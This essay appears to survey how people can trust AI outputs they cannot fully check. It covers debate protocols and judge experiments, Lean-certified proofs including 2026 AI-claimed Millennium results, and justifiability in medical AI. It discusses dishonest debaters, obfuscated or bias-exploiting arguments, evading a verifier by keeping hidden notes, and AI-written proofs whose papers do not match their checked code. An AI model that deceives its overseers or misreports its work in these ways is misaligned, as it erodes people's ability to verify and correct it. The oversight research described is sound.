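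Real debaters don't play perfectly. Two engines could debate Qc1 by playing the game to its end, and the judge would only need to recognize a win or a draw. But if White failed to win, the reason might be a mistake on move 60 rather than Qc1. If the engines were two copies of AlphaZero, both might also overrate the kind of position that Qc1 leads to, and the copy playing Black would then have no reason to look for the defence that White had overlooked.

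### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debater may know that a claim is false and still be unable to point to the error in the argument for it. Suppose the proposer argues that 91 is prime using smaller claims: no number from 2 to 4 divides it, no number from 5 to 9 divides it, and so on. The opponent can tell that 91 isn't prime without finding a factor. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 64. With a number this small, the opponent can also find the factors, 7 and 13, and see that the claim about 5 to 9 is false.

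With a number hundreds of digits long, the opponent can know that one of the smaller claims is false without being able to say which, and the proposer may not know either. This is because, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) points out, a fast test can show whether a large number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated. The judge can't simply side with an opponent who says "there is a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest opponent could say that about any sound argument. The same could happen in chess if an engine's evaluation suggested that a long plan must fail but its search couldn't find the faulty move.

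In prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose a conclusion holds if at least 90 of 100 smaller claims are true, but only 80 are, and neither debater can tell which ones are false. The opponent can give every claim an 80% chance of being true. Together, these estimates imply that the conclusion is false, and the proposer can't show that any one of them is badly wrong without knowing which claims are false.

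This works only if small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions, so debaters could still be dishonest about a few. An honest opponent may also need a different strategy for each dishonest proposer, which makes training harder.

In Li and colleagues' own method, the opponent picks a smaller claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the claims support the conclusion. In an example adapted from theirs, a statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even without knowing which papers are bad, the opponent can expose an error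 about one time in four by picking one of the 66 at random. Sixteen such picks would all miss less than 1% of the time.

If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one bad paper would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let the opponent object that such an argument is too sensitive, and the proposer then loses. They measure sensitivity with a number *ρ* such that a well-chosen random pick finds an error with probability at least 1/*ρ*. *ρ* is 4 when the proposer says that two-thirds of the papers support the assumption, and 10 for the schedule with ten requirements.

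A smaller claim may itself need a debate, so the method's chance of reaching an error falls with each level. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, one debate is guaranteed only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding an error, and it could take about 4,700 debates to bring the risk of missing it below 1%. Each debate may end with a human judgment, so this is a lot of work for one question, though far less than checking all 9.5 billion basic claims that 99 papers and five levels could produce. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it uses only human judgments and no information about how people reach them.

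The other drawback is that a proposer can lose while defending a true claim. Someone who says that most of 99 papers support a view, and can honestly cite 50, is right but loses because misjudging one paper would reverse the conclusion. Mathematical proofs and chess combinations are often just as sensitive to a single bad step, so someone still has to find any such step.

Debate also requires one of the two AI systems to argue for the right answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for calculations whose result would still hold if a small share of the answers they rely on were wrong. The verifier saves the AI system's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The system can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no record of the first question. In the paper's test, the calculation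 relied on many judgments from a simple program that recognizes handwritten digits. The verifier typically needed about 76 of those judgments, while doing the largest calculation directly would have taken 67 million. The method's guarantee fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

### Experiments with weaker judges

In the first tests of debate with human judges, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success when the judge couldn't see the text but the debaters could quote from it. Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. When the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time, judges were more accurate with debate.

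*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews these studies and gives two reasons for caution. Debate helped less when the judge could read the text, so part of the benefit came from the quotations. The studies also made consultancy look worse than necessary by forcing advisers to defend answers they believed were wrong. Debate had a smaller advantage when Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge.

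Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate could provide a better training signal for a strong model when a weaker one has to grade its answers. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known solutions. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right. The comparison condition had no critic. The score gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

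| Debaters / judge | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only a reviewed set of correct verdicts. With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, and the small changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often when they had a critic. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarized what the critic said without checking it.

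The judge seems to have gained mainly from the critic's first message. Later rebuttals changed few verdicts, and in the successful pairings the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's own. So before relying on debate, developers should find out whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Finding out whether the critic is better requires known answers. Without them, developers have to assume that a critic that is better on programming problems will also be better on the questions they care about. Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the judges' verdicts, so they don't know whether better grading leads to better models.

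Questioning can also fail completely when the questions are too hard for the judge. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one language model questioned another about its answers to multiple-choice questions, without any prescribed checks. The table shows how often the questioning model accepted the first answer unchanged.

| Questions | Model answering / model questioning | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
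|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (harder) | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (harder) | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% |

In the middle row, surviving the questions was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on the science questions, and Haiku accepted 6–9% of them. Haiku accepted more, 15%, when Sonnet was wrong without being told to be, but those mistakes were probably on harder questions, so the difference isn't evidence that lies are easier to catch than honest mistakes.

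Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained a strong model to write solutions that a small model could evaluate, and people with limited time then found the solutions easier to check too. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on human approval instead made faulty programs harder to read. Elasky and colleagues note that training for easier checking aims at clear reasoning rather than true conclusions.

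Splitting up an argument doesn't always make it easier to judge. In 2020, William Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A person who can't see the rest of an argument may not know what a step was supposed to achieve.

### Mistaken judges and selective debaters

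People may be better judges of debates than small models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference from debates in which each side had to defend its assigned statement for three rounds without conceding. However, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that arguments designed to exploit known biases could sway people's verdicts. The study selected arguments that had already changed at least one language model's verdict, so it shows that people are vulnerable, but not how often an ordinary debate would mislead them.

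Occasional wrong verdicts can do a lot of damage if developers use them for training. Lechner and colleagues studied this mathematically, with debaters who must learn what the judge counts as correct from its verdicts. When a learner is shown the answers directly, *k* wrong answers cause roughly *k* extra mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. With debate, on some problems a learner can succeed with at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but makes a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge is wrong *k* times. These are worst cases, and typical problems may be much easier.

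A judge can reach a correct verdict and still learn something false or irrelevant. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater shows that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief about the owners that nobody has examined. Holland and colleagues prove that in their model of debate, a small bias in each round can convey a lot over many rounds while hardly affecting the debater's chance of winning. Allowing the opponent to challenge a consistent bias across rounds reduces the problem but gives the judge more to check. They have not tested this with AI models or people.

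An engine could influence a chess player in the same way. Suppose it justifies a good move with a true remark about its two bishops, but the move works only because of a check three moves later. The player would accept a good move but learn to overrate bishops.

### Which decisions can be taken apart

A decision suits this kind of questioning if people can settle its smallest parts and agree on how those parts settle the whole. The schedule meets both conditions. A short chess combination does too, because anyone can recognize checkmate and the rules determine which replies are legal. The claim that a program sorts every list correctly also meets them, at least for someone trying to refute it, since one badly sorted list is enough. A mathematical proof in a formal language meets both conditions so completely that a computer can check every step.

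For other decisions, people can check the parts but can't tell from them whether the decision is right. Someone could confirm every poll a forecaster cites and still not know how much weight each deserves. A court can compare a suspect's listed convictions with its records, but people disagree about how many convictions should count against bail. Similarly, a biologist who checked only the distances between neighbouring atoms in an AlphaFold prediction could approve a protein whose two halves are wrongly positioned relative to each other.

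Positional judgments, such as AlphaZero's preference for Qc1, are especially hard to evaluate in parts. A strong player could divide this one into smaller claims, such as that White's knight is well placed on b3 at the end of the line and that Black's king remains exposed. A judge might accept both claims and still not know whether these advantages outweigh Black's, which is what the engine's score is supposed to indicate.

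An opponent could still look for a quick refutation. If Qc1 lost to a short forced line, as Re8 did, another strong engine would probably find the line, and a club player could confirm it on a board. If the engine finds no such line, the positional question is still open.

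## Proofs that are certified but not understood

Mathematicians can be justified in believing a theorem without knowing why it is true. The best-known example is the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border, not just a corner, have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this four-colour theorem in 1976, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could.

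### Colouring a map with four colours

Their strategy goes back to Alfred Kempe, who published a mistaken proof in 1879. Kempe assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them, so that four colours are enough for any smaller map. He looked for a piece that this map must contain and tried to show that one could remove it, colour the rest and put it back without a fifth colour. That would contradict the assumption, so no map would need five colours.

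Euler's formula shows which pieces to look for. Gonthier's *Formal Proof* first adjusts the map so that exactly three borders meet at every corner. For a map with *N* corners, *E* borders and *F* regions, the formula is *N* − *E* + *F* = 2. Each border has two ends, so 3*N* = 2*E*. Each border also belongs to two regions, so a region has 2*E*/*F* sides on average, which equals 6 − 12/*F*. This is less than six, so some region has five sides or fewer.

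A region with three neighbours can always be coloured, because one colour is left over. Four neighbours might use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in that order. Kempe then followed the chain of red and blue regions connected to the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swapping its two colours turns the red neighbour blue and leaves red free for the middle. If the chain does reach the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so a green–yellow swap works instead. With five neighbours, Kempe needed two swaps, and mathematicians took 11 years to notice that the first can make the second fail.

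Appel and Haken replaced the five-sided region with a list of larger pieces, called configurations. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, the final list had 1,482, and a computer checked that each could be removed and put back. A simpler proof from 1997 needed 633, but 137 of those involved about 20 million cases each.

Critics complained that Appel and Haken's 1976 proof had no structure that would help them see why four colours are enough, and that nobody could check the computer's part by hand. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's story about an early talk on the proof, where listeners over 40 couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, and those under 40 couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was. In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error, but Appel and Haken argued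 that it didn't affect the result.

### Gonthier's version and a new proof

Appel suggested that anyone with doubts could write a short program and repeat the calculations. Gonthier points out, however, that rerunning the same code on the same input can't reveal a programmer's mistake.

Gonthier's solution was to prove his checking program correct using Coq, a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs written in a formal language). He proved that whenever his program accepts a configuration, the configuration can be removed and put back as the theorem requires. Running the program then counted as a step in the proof, even if the run covered 20 million cases.

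Gonthier's team first tried this in 2000 on part of the 1997 code. They succeeded, but didn't know whether they had correctly described what the code was supposed to do. To find out, they had to formalise the entire theorem, which they finished in 2005. Its final statement depends on about 40 lines of definitions, of terms such as "map" and "adjacent", and about 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. Instead of reading the proof, sceptics now only have to read those lines and decide whether they describe what people mean by colouring a map.

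This settled the doubts about programming errors and hand calculations, but it did not produce a short explanation of why four colours are enough. Gonthier did learn from the work, because writing out every step forced his team to look for simplifications. They found what they believe is a new way to define planar maps, which are maps that can be drawn flat. Formalising the computer checks took them a few months of part-time work, while the underlying theory of maps took a few years. People who let an AI system write the formal proof avoid those years of work, but may miss what they would have learned from it.

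In March 2026, six mathematicians and computer scientists posted another computer proof, with a list of 8,202 configurations. They searched parts of maps that earlier proofs had ignored and found configurations that a program can remove many at a time. Colouring a map with *n* regions now takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps, compared with *n*² for the 1997 method. For a million regions, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. The proof explains more about how to colour maps, and its methods may help with maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut. But Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof that doesn't use a computer.

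### "Simon says"

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what counts as a proof. He held that a proof traditionally convinces mathematicians, can be written in a formal language, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and check it. The four-colour proof meets the first two conditions but is not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's work in a lifetime. Mathematicians accept the computer's result because they trust the machine, and their trust depends on what people have learned from experience about hardware and programs. Tymoczko concluded that the proof relies partly on an experiment, and that the theorem was the first that people knew *a posteriori*, from experience.

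Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about mathematicians on Mars. A genius called Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then starts announcing results with only the assurance that he has checked them himself. Other Martians can reconstruct some of his proofs but not all. They trust him so much that "Simon says" becomes an accepted justification in their mathematics. Tymoczko expected his readers to object that "Simon says" is no proof, and pointed out that "by computer" fills a gap in an argument in the same way. The difference is that the Martians have only Simon's reputation, while people have good evidence that computers are reliable, though that evidence is empirical.

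Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A long proof that nobody can follow may be an ordinary proof, and any doubts about it concern whether it is correct. On this view, Simon might have real proofs in his desk, but the Martians have no good way of knowing. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the computer's work was partly empirical but denied that this was new, because people who calculate by hand also rely on experience to trust the result. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known only *a posteriori*, but added that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's.

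Tyler Burge went further in 1998 and argued that people can know a theorem *a priori* even when they learn it from a computer. He holds that people are entitled to accept an intelligible statement presented to them as true, unless they have reason to doubt it, because intelligible statements normally come from a rational source. Reading the computer's printout gives people access to the theorem, as hearing a teacher would, but what they see is not part of their justification for believing it.

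Burge's argument is less convincing for a language model than for a program like Appel and Haken's, which people wrote to carry out reasoning they understood. Training on human approval can teach a model to make wrong arguments look better, so an intelligible argument from a model is weaker evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. Burge allows for this kind of reason for doubt.

Tymoczko also used "surveyable" in more than one way. Secco and Pereira distinguish checking every step from grasping why the steps together prove the theorem. People can grasp why the four-colour proof works, since its plan fits in a few paragraphs, but with some recent AI proofs they can neither check every step nor grasp why they work.

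### What Lean checks

Most of the recent AI proofs use Lean, a newer proof assistant. The user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Checking only a sample of the steps, as a reviewer with little time might, would be much weaker. If a proof has 10,000 steps and each independently has a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only about 37%.

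Having one computer check another's work isn't circular here. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel, unlike a language model, is a conventional program that applies strict rules. Programmers have also written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement of a theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and accidentally defines a prime as a positive whole number with no divisor larger than itself. Every positive whole number is then "prime", and the theorem follows from 4 = 1 + 3, 6 = 1 + 5 and so on. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be unproved.

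Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recommends four questions about any Lean proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Software can do most of the work on the last three, but a person who understands the problem has to answer the first.

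Lean also doesn't compare the formal proof with a written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the original is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted that proof, so the theorem is true, but the argument they submitted was wrong.

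### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the argument in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing it in Lean and checking it.

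Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, because the Lean code had compiled. However, mathematicians had learned little from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that it "is not written for humans" and doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine.

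In October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the paper and the Lean code don't match. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest theorem in the code needs *m* + 5. Lean never checked the paper's version, which is stronger because it reaches the same conclusion from less information. An estimate involving the fluid's pressure also differs, in both its formula and its proof.

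Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians therefore have good reason to believe the theorem but less reason to believe the paper. Anyone who wants to use the stronger lemma elsewhere has to check it first.

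On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a stronger result, that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported the claim.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in computer science. An advisory group of mathematicians had discussed the release with OpenAI, but IBTimes' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds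 of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed the findings.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two others, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. Lean would catch a wrong sign in a formal proof, but only about 42% of the main results had formal proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

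When a model attempts many problems and solves few, even a low rate of convincing mistakes can make a large share of its convincing proofs wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. That makes 74 wrong proofs, or about one in five of the convincing ones. Checking the proofs in Lean would remove the wrong ones, as long as people also checked that the formal statements matched the original problems.

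Some of the manuscripts are badly written. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems and thought it too unintelligible to send to a journal's reviewers. A badly written proof can still be correct, but experts will have more trouble finding any errors in it.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes their admission that they "do not claim to fully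 understand" the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not published.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the grounds for belief

The strongest certificate so far is for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he found with Anthropic's Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The proof uses the statement already in Mathlib, so nobody had replaced the problem with an easier one.

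This also settled one of the October claims. OpenAI's model had produced an argument for a weaker result, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis puts the real part of every relevant zero at exactly 1/2, so the weaker result must be true, but the manuscript's argument for it could still be wrong.

For a formalised result, the remaining doubts are about the statement and the checkers, and people can examine both without following the proof. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct. Anyone with enough computing power can check Alpöge's code without trusting him or Claude, whereas Simon's Martians had to trust the person who found the proof.

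Experts who read a proof can miss errors that Lean would catch, as the long acceptance of Kempe's proof shows. But they know what the theorem is supposed to say, they can often repair a small slip, and if they follow the argument they learn why the result is true. Kempe's proof was wrong, yet every later proof of the four colour theorem uses his colour swaps. How much an expert's approval is worth depends on the length of the proof and how closely the expert read it. If a manuscript only looks right and neither Lean nor an expert has checked it, readers can rely only on the model's past successes, most of them on other problems.

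unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, despite the certificate. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge himself can't yet explain the whole proof, and he warned that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

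## Decisions on which there is no agreed fact

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) opens with two examples of medical AI, one that predicts when patients will die and one that decides who receives a donated organ. The first is loosely based on a Stanford model that uses health records to estimate whether a patient will die in the next 3 to 12 months. A year later, a hospital can compare such predictions with the deaths that occurred, but no later event can show in the same way that the right patient received the organ.

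Suppose two patients need the same donor liver. Ana will die within weeks without it and would gain about 5 years of life from it. Ben could survive another year without it, would gain about 20 years, and may never get another offer. The liver would go to Ana under a rule that favours urgent cases, but to Ben under one that favours years gained. A system that predicted all these figures perfectly would still need a rule for weighing them, and people who accept the figures may disagree about the rule.

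### Justifiability in place of explainability

Babic and colleagues argue that explaining how the system works wouldn't tell a doctor whether a patient should hear the predicted date of death, or show that the organ queue was fair. They want automated decisions to be justifiable, which requires a "sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for the distribution of expected benefits and harms". If a system is both reliable and justifiable, they say, people can trust it even when nobody can explain it.

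The argument relies on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one example, John donates blood because he wants to know whether he has a contagious disease and the donation service will test for it. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. Similarly, explaining what caused a chess move doesn't show that the move was good.

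They add that popular explanation methods supply neither kind of reason. One method, LIME, takes a single decision, such as a bank's refusal to lend to Steve, and builds a simple weighted sum that gives the same result for him. The weights might suggest that a higher income would have got him the loan. But another applicant would get different weights, because a sum that matches the bank's model for Steve may not match it for other people. The weights describe the substitute model and don't establish whether the bank should have refused.

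They think an appeals court offers a better model. The appeals judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and doesn't try to find out what went on in that judge's mind. Medicine also manages without full explanations. Doctors have relied on paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain.

The criticism of LIME is convincing, but the wider claim that people can do without explanations is harder to accept. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent and otherwise fair organ-allocation program that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it, but it also shows why someone needs to understand the system. Suppose that ten patients in a queue of 10,000 drive such cars and would otherwise each have a 50% chance of an organ. The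 rule would reduce the average number of organs they receive from 5 to 4.5. No study of the results could detect that difference, so someone would have to find out which factors the program used.

In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The hospital's justification may hold if the White patients really are sicker, but it probably doesn't if the program fails to recognise illness in Black patients. Here too, the hospital can't tell whether its justification holds without learning something about how the program makes its errors.

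Justifications written after the decision are also easy to produce. If the program chooses Ana, the hospital can cite urgency, and if it chooses Ben, the hospital can cite the years he would gain. Both reasons are respectable, so giving one hardly tests the program. Requiring the hospital to apply its stated rule to other patients is a harder test. A hospital that favoured Ben for the 20 years he would gain can't rank a patient who would gain 4 years above one who would gain 15 unless it names another relevant difference. Babic and colleagues similarly object to a hospital that switches from treating the sickest to treating the poorest without giving a reason.

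### What "right" could mean here

How good a justification has to be depends on what would make the choice between Ana and Ben right. Many philosophers think that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone believes. If so, the choice has a correct answer, and the program's verdict is an estimate of it. Public opinion doesn't determine the answer, because slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had supported it. But people have no "moral microscope", as Babic and colleagues put it, for observing moral facts. On this view, an explanation should identify what makes the decision right, for instance that Ana's urgency matters more than Ben's extra years. Others can dispute that claim, but they have nothing like a chess tablebase to settle it.

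A second possibility is that the right decision is the one people would accept on reflection. In the method that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. An explanation then has to state a principle that Ana and Ben could both understand, and show what else follows from it. Ranking patients by years gained would put most 25-year-olds ahead of most 60-year-olds, and some people who liked the rule in Ben's case may reject it when they see this. Even after reflection, Ana and Ben could each hold a coherent set of beliefs and still disagree.

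The decision could also be right because it came from a fair procedure, such as drawing lots. No fact about Ana or Ben then has to support the result. The explanation still has to be faithful, because the result is right only if the hospital followed the procedure. If somebody fixed the draw, even a moving account of Ana's urgency would not justify the result. People also have to agree that the procedure suits the decision. Babic and colleagues think a random choice could be justifiable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but would ordinarily be a wrong way to allocate organs.

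The results of a decision procedure can be evidence about whether the procedure was fair. In one example, 50 White patients in poor health fill the first 50 places in a queue, and 50 younger, healthier Black patients fill the rest. Someone might defend even this order if it came from a random process. But a fair draw would put all the White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so anyone who saw that queue should doubt that the draw was fair.

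### Taking moral advice on trust

The argument from reliability implies that doctors should accept an AI system's verdicts on such questions if the system is more reliable than they are. Many philosophers think that moral questions are an exception. Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts. In her example, Eleanor enjoys meat but wonders whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes her. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she can't say why or work out whether the same reason applies to eggs or leather.

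Hills thinks that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. On Hills's account, as *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* describes it, moral understanding is a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Understanding may also affect the worth of what people do. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects this idea with Kant's demand that people act because of their duty, not merely in line with it. If Eleanor gives up meat only because her friend told her to, the reasons that make eating meat wrong play no part in her choice.

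Critics have several replies. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that advice yields at most knowledge and that relying on it is therefore less than ideal, but points out that this doesn't show Eleanor would do better to ignore reliable advice. She could accept her friend's answer and keep thinking about the reasons. *A plea for moral deference* goes further and rejects the consensus that something is wrong with deferring.

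Defenders of deference also point to the people a decision affects. Suppose a doctor would choose correctly for 80 of 100 patients on her own and for 95 with an adviser's help. If she forgoes that help in order to develop her own moral understanding, 15 more patients receive a wrong decision, which is a heavy burden to place on others for the sake of her education.

The adviser could also give its reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that the listener simply accepts from testimony in which speaker and listener work together, and argues that the cooperative kind can produce understanding. An AI system that set out the case for Ana could help a doctor in this way, and the doctor would then judge the reasons herself.

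These replies make a good case for deferring to an adviser known to be reliable, but it is hard to know whether an AI system is reliable on moral questions. Developers could test it on questions that almost everyone answers alike, such as whether slavery is wrong. But doctors would want its help with disputed cases like Ana's, and success on easy questions is weak evidence about those. To test it on disputed cases, somebody would have to supply the answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early system, MedEthEx, that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments. The ethicist scored the possible responses to each case on four duties, such as respect for the patient's autonomy, and marked one response as right. The system couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated the views of one ethicist.

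Another reason for doctors to want more than a verdict is that they owe Ben an answer. A chess player who follows AlphaZero's choice of Qc1 doesn't have to justify the move to anyone else. But if a doctor tells Ben only that the system chose Ana, he has no reasons to assess or dispute.

### When people prefer the model's advice

People seem to like the moral advice that language models give. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They also found the model's advice more thoughtful and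 more correct, but there was no significant difference in nuance.

"Correct" was one of the ratings, so it records whether the advice seemed correct to the raters. No list of right answers to the 50 dilemmas exists. The ratings therefore measure approval, which supports an answer only if the raters approve right answers more often than wrong ones, and nobody can measure either rate here. The paper's title appropriately refers only to "perceived" expertise.

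Writing style may account for some of the approval. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. The adults preferred GPT-4's evaluations to people's. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that undergraduates wrote the human answers and attributes the models' higher ratings to style. Appiah is a much stronger writer than most undergraduates, so this criticism doesn't directly apply to the 2025 study. Researchers could check whether raters are responding to the verdict by having the model argue for the opposite one on each dilemma in equally polished prose. If the ratings stayed the same, the raters would be responding to something else.

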